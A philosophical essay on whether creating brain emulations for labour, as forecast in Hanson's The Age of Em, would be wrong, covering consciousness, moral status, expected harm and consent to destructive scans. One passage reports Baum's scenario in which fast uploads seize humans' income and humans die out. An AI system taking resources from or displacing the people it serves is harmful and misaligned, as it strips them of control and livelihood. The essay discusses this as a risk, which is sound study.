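# The Ethics of Creating Brain Emulations for Work, and of Describing Such a Future Without Condemning It

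## Brain emulations and the scenario behind the question

A brain emulation is a running computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think, talk and work as that person would. Nobody has made one. The idea is common in science fiction, and researchers have taken it seriously for some time. In *Whole brain emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom laid out a technical roadmap after a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and noted that "copyable" brains could have a substantial economic impact.

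In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes a society in which emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work. Most ems earn barely enough to keep running, and many last only a few hours. Hanson describes this world much as an economic historian describes a past one, with little praise or blame. The book set off a dispute about whether it would be wrong to create such a world, and whether it was wrong to describe it so calmly.

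### From a brain to a program

To make an em, a scanner records where each cell in a particular brain is, what type it is, and which other cells it connects to. Neuroscientists supply a model of each type of cell, which gives the signals the cell sends out in response to the signals that come in. A computer then runs all the cell models together, connected as they are in the scan. With real or virtual eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, the em can hold a conversation or do a job.

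In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Andy Fitch, Hanson compares creating ems to porting software. Someone who wants to move a program from an old computer to a new one could write a new program that behaves like the old one, but they would need to understand the old one in some detail. Or they could write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old hardware, so the old program runs even if nobody knows how it works. Ems are made the second way, so engineers have to understand the brain's hardware, meaning its cells, but not the thoughts and habits that run on it.

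If nobody understands how the mind in the machine works, nobody can redesign it much either. Hanson assumes that people can switch an em on or off, copy it, erase it, and run it fast or slow, but can otherwise make only a limited range of tweaks. So ems stay recognisably human. They get angry, fall in love and compete for status, as did the original, the biological person whose brain was scanned. The first scans would probably destroy the brain.

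Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation only if it does so by reproducing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might copy the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there isn't one. Hanson's ems are emulations in this strict sense.

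Once a person runs as a program, an operator can copy that program onto blank hardware. There are then two people, with the same memories up to that moment and different experiences afterwards. Hanson reckons that ems could afford to save a backup every five subjective minutes (minutes as the em experiences them), so it is easy to pause someone and resume them later. An operator can just as easily erase an em by deleting a file. Doubling an em's speed roughly doubles the cost of running it, over a range from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster.

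Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives two examples of what employers could do with these powers. In the first, a surgeon em gets a good night's sleep, and the hospital saves a copy in the morning. The surgeon works until tired, then finishes the current operation. The hospital then deletes the tired em and starts again from the rested copy, so the surgeon never needs a second night's sleep. In the second, one em goes on holiday every day, while a firm makes a thousand copies of it each morning, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holiday, and at any moment about 99.9% of the firm's ems are at work.

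An em can also slow down to make its savings last. If a year at normal speed costs $100, a year at a thousandth of that speed costs ten cents, which an em can cover indefinitely by putting $10 in a bond that pays 1%. But this em lives through only about one week every twenty years.

Hanson calls a copy made for one short task a "spur". When the task is over, the spur ends or retires, perhaps to a very slow and cheap existence like the one described above.

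### The world of *The Age of Em*

The low wages come from ordinary supply and demand. Today excellent programmers are scarce, so a firm that wants a thousand of them has to find each one and pay them well. With ems, the firm finds one excellent programmer and makes a thousand copies. Other firms copy other excellent programmers, and all the copies compete for the same jobs. As long as a job pays more than it costs to run an em, someone can profit by running another, so wages fall until they are close to that cost.

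Hanson thinks it would take only about 1,000 scanned humans competing for jobs, and about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, to push almost all wages down to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. For an em, this is a subsistence wage, enough to cover hardware, energy and upkeep with little left over.

Employers would copy only the best workers, so a population that might run to trillions would be copied from a tiny number of originals. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, most ems are copies of the "best few hundred humans", and Hanson gave Fitch a similar number. In the book's summary, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one original. Hanson compares these people to Olympic gold medallists and heads of state. They work for half or more of their waking hours, perhaps twelve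 hours in each subjective day. Spurs do most of the work, often in stints of about an hour. Using them cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but loses whatever the copy might have learned on the job.

Although their wages are near subsistence, most ems have office jobs in virtual offices and spend their limited leisure in virtual surroundings of spectacular comfort and beauty. They need never be hungry, sick or in physical pain. Hanson tells readers who still find the wages alarming that almost all humans lived on near-subsistence pay until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion still do. The economist Bryan Caplan quoted that passage at Econlib (2016) as an example of Hanson's attempts at reassurance backfiring. Caplan has a point, because the history makes em wages less bizarre but doesn't settle whether anyone should create more such lives.

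Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two of calendar time before something stranger replaces it. But a typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, so it experiences the era as millennia. The em economy doubles in size every few weeks. Ordinary humans live on its margins and can't earn wages, though as a group they own a lot of capital and get richer fast.

Hanson openly assumes competitive markets and light regulation, and focuses more on the em era once it has settled down than on the transition into it. Hanson also assumes that other kinds of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive, because otherwise there would be little demand for em labour. That assumption looks much weaker now than in 2016, since AI built without brain scans has moved far ahead of emulation. Hanson never claimed much certainty, however, and put the odds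 of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand, according to Fitch. In a passage quoted by Slate Star Codex, Hanson sets a looser standard, expecting the analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if the key assumptions hold, and at least 10% after accounting for the chance that they fail.

### How far the technology has come

So far, researchers can build partial models of very small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues divide brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its wiring, and running a model of it in some kind of body. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

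Mapping has advanced furthest. Complete wiring maps exist for a tiny worm and for the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single connections is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in that piece. Recording is less advanced, and no one has yet recorded the individual activity of more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

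That gap is a particular problem for the cell models. A wiring map shows which neurons connect and at how many points. As the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), it leaves out how strong each connection is, how long signals take to cross it, and the electrical properties of the cells. Modellers have to guess these, borrow them from other studies, or fit them to data.

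In March 2026 a company called Eon Systems attracted wide attention for a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the system and its limits fairly openly. The brain is an existing model of about 140,000 simplified neurons, built from a published wiring map. A small number of its output neurons control direction and speed, while separate controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. The model includes vision, but it has little effect on what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

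Representatives of the company had nonetheless spoken of "uploading" a fly. *The digital sphinx*, a University of Washington paper, replied to that claim. The researchers connected the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body through a trainable network and got the fly to walk. As one reviewer put it, this proves that matching outputs "does not mean the internal dynamics are themselves emulated". Another reviewer wanted an obvious control, scrambling the worm's wiring to see whether the fly still walked.

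Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues ran a control of this kind on a different model in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). They turned a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple neurons and, without training it, put it in a virtual body among obstacles and sources of odour. It reached 95% of the sources. When they shuffled the wiring, keeping each neuron's number of connections but changing its partners, it reached 18%, so the network's success depended partly on which neurons were connected to each other.

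It is harder to say how much the network was doing. A hand-written rule worked out which way the fly should turn, and the network mostly determined whether it should approach or avoid. The model has no electrical synapses (direct electrical links between cells), no neuromodulation (chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave) and no spontaneous activity. Because of omissions like these, an odour sets off 68% of the model's cells in a region important for smell memory, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly.

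Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) describes the September 2026 map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which covers over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The map can't run until someone adds a model. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain say that modelling it "remains out of reach". *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of brains with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade. For humans, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a guess of a few decades. These dates are uncertain because nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

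### Making, living and describing

People who object to *The Age of Em* may be objecting to different things. They may think it wrong to make emulations for work, in which case they blame whoever scans, copies, employs and erases them. They may think there is something wrong with living as an emulation, in which case they blame the emulation or the person who volunteers to become one. Or they may think it wrong to describe all this without condemning it, in which case they blame the author.

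One of these charges can be true when another is false. A person born into slavery does nothing wrong by going on living, however guilty the slaveholder is. A historian who presents a plantation's accounts in a neutral tone may or may not be at fault, but the slaveholder's guilt isn't enough to show that the historian is. And even if making ems turned out to be harmless, a writer could still do wrong by misleading people about them.

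In Hanson's world, ems often do the copying themselves, which complicates the distinction between making an emulation and living as one. An em who splits off a spur at the start of the working day is doing both. It seems cleanest to count every decision to copy or erase as a question about making, whoever decides. The rest of an em's conduct, such as accepting the work and its terms, then falls under "living as one".

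Whether the scenario is likely is a separate question from whether it is desirable. The Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016) complains that debate about the book's details draws attention away from another question: "Is this the future that we want?" The same review quotes Hanson's description of the book as a "no-action baseline", an account of what probably happens if nobody intervenes, which might help people decide whether to intervene. Hanson claims only to describe this future, and a reader can accept his forecast as accurate while rejecting the world it describes as terrible.

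This is also why it makes sense to ask whether making ems for work would be wrong if it were possible. Someone who replies that emulation will never work may be right, but they haven't answered the question, and they will have no answer ready if the technology does arrive.

The supposition is only that the program behaves as the person would and can be reliably copied, paused, sped up and erased. It leaves open whether the program feels anything, whether wages would collapse, and whether governments would let them. It also leaves out the half-working emulations of people that would probably come before a good one. Someone could think the finished technology would be fine to use and still object to how it was developed.

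## Whether an emulation can be wronged

A being has moral status if others can wrong it. A lathe has none, because someone who wrecks it may wrong its owner but not the lathe. A hospital that deletes a tired surgeon emulation after every shift wrongs the emulation only if emulations have moral status, as people do.

The fullest argument that they are comes from philosophers and has two parts. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that a good enough copy of a conscious brain would itself be conscious, meaning that there would be something it is like to be that copy. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that a being with no morally relevant difference from humans deserves the same consideration as humans. Put together:

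1. A computer could run a perfect functional copy of a brain, in which every part responds to its inputs exactly as the matching part of the brain would.
2. If someone replaced a person's neurons one by one with parts like these, the person's consciousness would neither vanish at some point nor fade away.
3. So a complete functional copy would be conscious, in much the same way as its original.
4. If two beings deserve different moral consideration, some relevant difference between them must explain why.
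5. A human and a conscious functional copy of a human have no such difference.
6. So the copy deserves the same moral consideration as a human.

Neither paper states the whole argument in this form. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude only that *some* possible artificial beings deserve humanlike consideration, and most of the disagreement is about whether ems are among them.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

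Chalmers assumes the first premise, and notes that it would fail if neurons did something that no computer can calculate. The physicist Roger Penrose has suspected that human insight depends on something like this. But the worry is much weaker if we assume that emulation works, because an em that does the surgeon's job as the surgeon would has whatever insight the job requires, or a perfect substitute for it.

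Suppose that tiny robots enter someone's brain. Each robot learns to imitate one neuron and then takes its place, sending the neighbouring cells the signals that the neuron would have sent. This continues until no neurons are left. The person behaves just as they would have without the robots, and still says they are conscious. What has happened to their consciousness?

Consciousness might have disappeared all at once, when the robots replaced one particular component. But they could have replaced that component in ten smaller steps. Then either consciousness would fade over the ten steps, or replacing a single, even smaller part would eliminate it. Chalmers finds it extremely unlikely that replacing one neuron, or a piece of one, could do that.

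Consciousness might instead have faded. Someone at the halfway stage might then, for example, experience colours only as black and white, yet still describe sunsets as before and believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds this implausible too, because a conscious being would be functioning perfectly well while deeply out of touch with their own experience. The remaining possibility is that consciousness stays throughout.

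The fading case seems the most open to a sceptic's objection. The set-up guarantees that the person won't report a change, because the new parts produce the same reports that the neurons would have. So the lack of a reported change isn't evidence that the experience survived. Chalmers also has to claim that a mind in good working order couldn't be so wrong about itself. That's plausible, but nobody has shown it, and Chalmers grants that the process could conceivably turn people into zombies, meaning beings that act conscious but feel nothing.

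An employer would make an em from a scan rather than through the gradual process, which uses robots. But both methods produce systems organised in the same way, so if consciousness depends on how a system is organised now, both systems have it. Whether the em is *the same person* as the original is a separate question, on which Chalmers has no settled view. An employer could wrong an em even if it were an entirely new person.

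### From consciousness to equal status

Hardly anyone rejects the fourth premise. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that denying it would make ethics arbitrary, and that anyone who ranks one kind of being above another should be able to name the difference that justifies the ranking. They think only psychological and social differences qualify, so what a being is made of matters only if it affects what the being thinks and feels, or how it relates to others.

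One possibly relevant difference between ems and humans is that ems are easy to copy. If a firm can restore a deleted em from a backup, deleting it seems less serious than killing a human. Schwitzgebel and Garza partly agree. They think that if one being splits into five and one of the five dies ten minutes later, this is less of a tragedy than the death of a unique person. But this difference matters mainly for death, because a copy that spends a year in misery lives through the whole year however many other copies there are.

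Ems routinely sign contracts, so it would be odd to argue, following Hobbes, that we owe them nothing because we have no social contract with them. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that people would owe *more* to artificial beings they made than to human strangers, somewhat as parents owe more to their own children.

Their paper gives less help on whether ems are conscious. They point out that even John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that running the right program is enough for a mind, allows that some machine might have one. That is enough for their conclusion about possible beings, but it does little to show that ems would be conscious, because an em is a program running on a computer, the kind of thing Searle had doubts about.

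### Caplan's objection and Hanson's replies

Bryan Caplan rejects the second premise. Caplan (2016) expects most ems to be slaves in effect, and calls this a "great outcome", because humans would be rich and safe and the ems would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. This verdict depends heavily on the claim that ems feel no pain. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), Caplan writes that if simulated humans are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish".

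At Econlib, Caplan gives a reason to think emulations would feel nothing. We observe only our own feelings and infer everyone else's, and a careless observer could easily infer feelings where there are none. A diary contains claims to have feelings. *War and Peace* expresses more complicated feelings than most people do, and a mouse expresses much simpler ones, yet we think the mouse is conscious and the novel isn't. So acting as if it has feelings isn't enough to show that a machine has them.

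This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that acting conscious proves something is conscious. But the replacement argument is about things that work like a brain on the inside. Diaries, novels, and the video games and chess programs that Caplan also mentions work nothing like a brain, so they don't refute the argument.

In 2009, while debating cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) with Hanson, Caplan gave an argument that bears on whether an emulation can be wronged. In Bet On It's *A Philosophical Bet*, he says that taking neuroscience seriously should lead us to conclude that feelings require a biological brain. You could put out a fire by pouring a real brain over it, but nobody expects a simulated brain to do that. Chalmers agrees that computers don't reproduce everything they simulate, since a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. But a simulated computer really is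 a computer. The fire example supports Caplan's conclusion only if consciousness is like wetness, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Two readers of Caplan's posts at Econlib raised thought experiments that point in opposite directions. Tom Davies asked at what point in a neuron-by-neuron replacement Caplan would expect to lose consciousness. Matt Skene cited a case from the philosopher Ned Block, in which everyone in China presses buttons and sends radio signals to copy the activity of a brain. It seems bizarre that this arrangement would have a headache, but also that replacing the four-billionth neuron would end one. Neither intuition deserves much trust, because both cases are so far from anything people have dealt with.

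In Overcoming Bias' *Philosophy Kills*, also from the cryonics argument, Hanson gives his main reply to Caplan, that "you have never felt anything other than the signals sent between your cells". He points out that the body constantly replaces its atoms without anyone noticing. If new parts sent each other the same signals, he sees no reason to call the result a mere simulation. Caplan answered that this begs the question, and he seems right. Even if scientists find only signals inside a head, it doesn't follow that signals are enough to produce feeling.

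Hanson has a better argument, in another post at Overcoming Bias, against the idea that feeling is an extra ingredient beyond the ordinary physical parts. If this ingredient causes people to say that they have feelings, it affects matter strongly and reliably, and physicists should have detected it by now. If it doesn't, people would say they had feelings whether they had them or not, which is a problem for Caplan because he relies so much on introspection.

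But someone who doesn't believe in an extra ingredient can still doubt that ems would feel anything. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) describes an objection from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who suggests that consciousness might come from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form. This would be ordinary physics, but a model that copied only which signals each neuron sends would leave it out. Mandelbaum's view also has trouble explaining what happens halfway through the replacement. Still, it seems like the strongest form of the doubt, because Hanson's point about physicists doesn't apply to it.

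By 2016 Hanson had mostly stopped arguing the point. Caplan wrote in his Econlib review that the book "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind" while treating ems as people throughout. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that this was a complaint about "language and emphasis", and that nobody could read a book that kept replacing the word "people" with a disclaimer. That's a fair defence of a forecast, since the predicted wages and working hours are the same whether or not ems feel anything. But it gives no reason to think that they do, so it doesn't help a reader judge whether the em world would be good.

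To say that using ems harms no one, Caplan must assume both that ems feel nothing and that only beings with feelings can have moral status. Schwitzgebel and Garza note that Kantian philosophers put most weight on the capacity to reason. An em with no inner life would still make plans and promises, and object to being erased. Most people will probably side with Caplan, but they'd be relying on a guess about ems and on a moral view that some philosophers reject.

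### Successors with no experience

Caplan's great outcome includes living humans who enjoy the wealth. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, doubts that they would last. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, Baum expects fast, clever uploads to find a way to take the humans' income, after which the humans die out unless the uploads choose to support them. There may still be plenty of good experience in the world if the uploads are conscious, but if they aren't, the em economy goes on doubling every few weeks with nobody left to benefit. Baum sees some reason to expect uploads to be conscious but thinks the science is far from settled, and counts the chance that they wouldn't be as a reason not to upload anyone.

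Caplan shares this fear. He writes at Econlib that preferring a world of trillions of AIs and no humans to the present one "could well be the greatest normative error ever made".

People could mistakenly treat persons as tools, or hand the world over to tools in the belief that they are persons. Precautions against these two mistakes only partly conflict. A government could ban the forced labour of emulations, in case they can suffer, and also refuse to let them replace humans, in case they can't.

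### Sandberg's principle and the virtual flies

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, proposes a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals. It holds that people should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as its original, and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that there will probably be no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, so it's better to be safe than sorry. A laboratory with an emulated mouse might give it virtual painkillers, or leave the pain system out of the model. Sandberg also argues that even people who doubt that human emulations feel anything or deserve rights should assume that they do.

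Applying the principle requires knowing that something is an emulation and how people ought to treat the original. In September 2026, the case of the fruit fly raised doubts about both.

Soon after Google and its partners released the wiring map of the male fly, programmers began connecting models based on it to whatever software they had. One virtual fly appeared on a computer desktop, another was connected to *Super Mario 64*, and a clip of a third playing *Beat Saber*, a virtual-reality rhythm game, circulated online. According to Mineault, people also turned the fly into a cryptocurrency trader, and at least one Reddit user suggested that the virtual fly was being tortured.

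Mineault answers that nobody has uploaded a fly, that virtual fly brains aren't conscious, and that no one has built a torture machine for them. Most of the demos whose code Mineault could find don't run the whole loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The *Beat Saber* model was trained too heavily on a single track, couldn't play others, and made little use of its visual input. Some other projects put a flexible, separately trained controller on top of the wiring, and that controller could do the job without the wiring. Even the serious research models are crude. Mineault describes a 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues that gives every neuron identical properties and sets connection strengths by multiplying the wiring map by one constant, found by trial and error.

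This is a convincing case that nobody uploaded a fly. It doesn't quite prove that the models feel nothing, because there is no agreed test for that. But Chalmers's argument requires parts that behave just as the neurons do, and the parts of these models don't come close. So the main reason to think an em would be conscious doesn't apply to these simulated flies.

Strictly speaking, the principle of analogy doesn't apply to a game built around tormenting the fly, because the model isn't an emulation. Even if we set that aside and treat the model as a fly, the principle is very permissive, because people do more or less what they like to flies. In the United Kingdom, as *The Interests of Digital Minds* explains, researchers need a licence to experiment on living vertebrates or cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives), so the requirement doesn't cover flies.

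The trouble with such a game may lie in the player. Sandberg says that whoever pinches the simulated tail of an emulated mouse acts on the same "cruel impulse" as someone who pinches a real one. Quoted in Inverse, he describes "indirect" theories, on which animals don't count morally for their own sake, but how we treat them matters because of our duties to humanity. On such a theory, tormenting a virtual fly could be bad even if the fly experiences nothing.

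Matt Webb, a technology blogger, comes near this position in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026). He reports a "moral queasiness" about the demos and traces it to a lack of respect, though he doesn't think the model is sentient or that anyone is trapped inside it. The wiring came from a living animal, and he asks what will happen when it comes from a cat or a human baby if nobody takes that seriously with a fly. He also sees a small chance that something like this model will be an ancestor of software that does feel. He thinks it would be absurd to stop the demos when laboratories have bred and etherised countless millions of real flies, but he would like people to start practising a little gratitude and respect.

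This is weak as a slippery slope argument, because people have always swatted flies without becoming careless about babies. It's more persuasive as a point about timing, because people will probably form habits about how to treat emulations long before anyone works out which ones can feel.

Under the principle of analogy, we should treat an emulation as we treat the original. This puts almost no limits on how we treat an emulated fly, but many on how we treat a human em, because the original had full human rights.

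### A million copies and a 10% chance

Suppose a firm runs a million copies of an em and makes each one do a year of forced labour. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that copies like these are conscious. The usual way to handle a risk like this is to multiply the size of the harm by its probability:

1,000,000 copies × 1 year × 0.1 = 100,000 person-years of forced labour.

By this reasoning, the firm's plan is on average about as bad as forcing 100,000 humans to work for a year. But the copies all work in the same way, so presumably either all of them are conscious or none are. There is a 90% chance that the firm harms nobody and a 10% chance that it enslaves a million people.

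The expected harm remains large even under moderate scepticism about whether the copies are conscious. At a 1% chance, it is still 10,000 person-years, and it falls below one person-year only if the chance is under one in a million. Under Sandberg's rule for human emulations, the firm skips this calculation and treats all million copies as people.

The sum assumes that each copy's year counts separately. This seems right if the copies are doing different jobs. It's less obvious if they run in lockstep on the same inputs, because someone might say that there is only one experience and the extra hardware is redundant.

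A common complaint is that the 10% is made up. Babic and Wilson (2026) argue in *The Problem of Other AI Minds* that the main philosophical justifications for believing in other people's minds, even if they work for humans and some animals, are unlikely to tell us whether an AI is conscious. If that's right, we can't check the 10% against past cases, as a forecaster can with a 10% chance of rain. Caplan said in Bet On It that he and Hanson disagreed about priors, meaning how likely each found the idea before looking at any evidence. Someone else might put the probability at 0.01%, which would reduce the expected harm from 100,000 person-years to 100.

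The firm can't find out whether an em is conscious by asking it. Sandberg told Live Science that philosophers may need a human emulation they can ask, "Do you feel conscious? And are you in pain?" But an em behaves as its original would, so it will say yes to the first question whether or not it feels anything. The same answer appears in Caplan's diary. The interview might reveal a botched emulation, but it can't distinguish a conscious em from a perfect unconscious one. The firm may therefore never get a better estimate of the probability that an em is conscious. It still has to decide, and if it goes ahead, it is betting that the probability is low.

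Many others object that the multiplication breaks down for tiny probabilities and huge numbers. In a world with a trillion ems, a one-in-a-million chance that ems are conscious still gives a million expected victims, so even people who are almost certain that ems feel nothing would have to base policy on that figure. The objection may be right, but 10% isn't tiny, and few people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

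People who take rights seriously also object that the multiplication would permit the firm to go ahead if the benefits were large enough, for instance if the copies' work would spare humans 200,000 years of equally miserable labour. A demolition crew that sees a 10% chance of people inside a building searches it, or waits if it can't, rather than weighing a tenth of their deaths against the value of the site. Schwitzgebel and Garza similarly recommend that people avoid designing AIs whose moral status is unclear. Chomanski reports that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants to ban research on artificial consciousness altogether, for fear that researchers will create enormous suffering without realising it, while John Basl favours milder precautions.

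However, the demolition crew can eventually search the building, while the firm may never be able to check whether its ems can be wronged. A rule against creating ems while this is unclear might therefore prevent them from ever being created, including any who would have been glad to exist.

The firm could still use ems without forcing them to work, by letting any copy stop when it wants to. This would lose the firm some output if the copies aren't conscious, but would avoid enslaving a million people if they are. Given the 10% figure, that looks like an easy choice, and only someone very confident that the copies aren't conscious would reject it.

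## What consent to a brain scan can cover

The obvious defence for a firm accused of mistreating its ems is that the original signed a contract. Patients' consent is the main reason we don't call surgery assault. If a programmer reads and understands the terms, then lets a firm scan their brain and put the resulting ems to work, it may seem that nobody has grounds for complaint.

A living human signs the contract, but emulations that don't exist yet will do the work. Whether the signature binds them seems to depend on whether they are the same person as the signer. The signer's survival of the scan seems to depend on this too.

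### Whether the original survives

A destructive scan produces an em and destroys the brain. On what Chalmers calls the optimistic view, the person has survived and now runs on a computer. On the pessimistic view, the person has died and someone very similar has begun to exist.

Steven Poole, who reviewed *The Age of Em* for the *Guardian*, writes that if someone announces that they will upload his consciousness and then destroy his body, "I will take this as a threat of murder". In *Guardian on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that not everyone needs to share Poole's feelings. He argues that a few willing people out of billions would be enough to fill the em world, and that if there were only a few, each would earn trillions.

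Poole's point was partly about the forecast. The first ems would have ordinary human minds, so they might be as horrified as he is, and then much of the strange society in the book would never develop. Hanson has a good answer, which is that firms would copy the people who aren't horrified. But this doesn't show that the volunteers are right about surviving, and if they are wrong, they die however large the fee. Still, "murder" seems like the wrong word for something a person freely agrees to. A better comparison, from a Live Science report on Sandberg's work, is assisted suicide with an unknown probability of "success".

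Chalmers gives an argument for each view. The argument for the pessimistic view starts with a scan that leaves Dave's brain intact, so that there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. It's natural to think that BioDave is Dave, with Dave's friends and possessions, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it's hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. If a technician scanned Dave, started the em, and came back an hour later to kill BioDave, most people would say that the technician had killed Dave. A destructive scan seems to differ only in that it copies Dave and destroys his brain at the same time.

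Chalmers again uses gradual replacement to argue for the optimistic view. If surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, and Dave is gone by the end, either one of the replacements killed him or he died by degrees. The surgeons could replace a single neuron at a time, and it's hard to believe that losing one neuron kills anybody. So Dave probably survives. The surgeons could also do the whole job in hours, minutes or seconds. Replacing everything at once is the limit of this process, and there's no obvious reason for Dave to survive the fast version but not the instant one.

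These arguments can't both be right. Chalmers thinks the pessimist should answer that the intermediate stages matter, much as a ship stays the same ship if its owner replaces the planks one by one, but not if somebody builds a duplicate. The optimist should answer that in the first story Dave splits, and survives as both BioDave and DigiDave. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate to have a destructive scan.

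The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people worry too much about which answer is true. Parfit (1995), in *The Unimportance of Identity*, starts with a machine that destroys a traveller's body while recording the state of every cell, so that another machine can build a perfect copy on Mars. Some people regard this as a fast way to travel, and others as a terrible mistake. In Parfit's view there is no soul or other extra thing that either gets to Mars or doesn't. A person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events. His main argument, which Parfit (1993) defends against a critic, goes roughly like this:

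1. If someone divides into two people, their relation to each of the two contains what matters in survival.
2. That relation isn't identity, because one person can't be two different people.
3. So identity isn't what matters.

*What Matters in Survival*, a set of course notes, expresses the idea as PI = R + U. Personal identity (PI) is psychological continuity (R) plus uniqueness (U). R is the right kind of connection between earlier and later memories, intentions and character, and U means that only one future person has this connection. Parfit thinks nearly all the value is in R. If one successor would be good enough, adding a second shouldn't turn survival into death. Many people will find this hard to accept. As Parfit argued in *A Response* (1987), most of us have strong beliefs about what our identity involves, even if we aren't aware of them.

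If Parfit is right, a destructive scan might be no great loss to the original. The weak point is the premise that a scan preserves what matters. In the standard example of division, surgeons put the two halves of a brain into two bodies, so each successor has half of the old brain, whereas an em has none of it. Someone could accept the argument for half-brains and still reject it for scans. *Replication Ethics* (2017) argues similarly that even if an emulation is conscious, it doesn't follow that we should identify it with the person scanned as we identify ourselves now with ourselves a second later.

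*Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, a post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, compares uploading to the splitting of an early embryo into identical twins. Its answer to whether the embryo survives is "Maybe. Yes, and also no." It suggests that a patient considering uploading should ask whether what matters to them will continue.

Volunteers can consent to a scan even though philosophers haven't settled whether they would survive it. Adults consent to operations with unknown odds, and it seems enough for the firm to admit that the volunteer may die, rather than sell the scan as immortality. Someone with a month to live risks much less than a healthy programmer, who could lose decades.

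### What people in the field expect

McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed people with a personal interest in the answer. Biostasis covers cryonics and similar ways of preserving people, and emulation is one proposed way of reviving them. The survey went to 46 people who work or have worked in the field, drawn from the researchers' own contacts and the speakers at a conference, and 22 answered between April and June 2025.

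One question asked respondents to imagine an emulation done as well as possible and say whether it would revive them. Thirteen "mostly or fully" expected it to revive them with continuity of experience, and three leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected that it would not revive them. So 73% at least leaned towards revival.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that this question is flawed because "mostly" does not mean "fully". The difference matters a great deal for consent, because someone who is certain of surviving and someone who thinks it 80% likely could give the same answer, but the second would be accepting a one-in-five chance of death. Anyone who would never want biostasis was also told to answer as they imagined a particular person who had signed up for it would, so some answers may be guesses about other people. People who work in biostasis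 are likely to be optimistic about it, because they chose the field and some have money in it.

Other groups are less confident. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of cryonicists felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter, and a poll of philosophers in which 40.1% considered the teletransporter death and 35.2% considered it survival. Chalmers reports that in a 2009 poll, more chose survival (38%) than death (31%).

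These numbers support Hanson's claim that some people would volunteer, but they are poor evidence that the volunteers would survive. Interviewing the first ems wouldn't help much. One respondent observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. A firm could therefore collect testimonials from happy ems whether or not the originals had survived.

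McKenzie and colleagues add that people who expect to survive as the em have more reason to worry about who controls the computer because, if they are right, whatever the em's owner does to it will happen to them.

### One scan, a thousand successors

Suppose a firm offers to scan the brain of a programmer called Ana, destroying it in the process, and start 1,000 ems from the scan. One of them will receive a large fee and live as she pleases. The other 999 must work for the firm for ten subjective years and may not quit. Ana understands all this and signs.

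If Ana will be each of the 1,000, she has made a bad bargain. Say that the free em's life is worth 50 good years to her, and that each worker's term is as bad as losing one year. Then the total is

50 − 999 × 1 = −949 years.

The free em's life would have to be worth more than 999 years for Ana to break even. Treating the scan as a lottery in which she will wake up as just one of the ems doesn't help, because she then has a 99.9% chance of being a worker. She may be tempted anyway because she imagines waking up rich, but of the 1,000 ems who will remember imagining that, 999 will be workers.

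If the ems are other people, Ana has agreed to the forced labour of 999 others for a fee that none of them will get. Nobody has the right to do that. A woman can't sign an employment contract for her identical twin, even if she is sure her twin would like the job.

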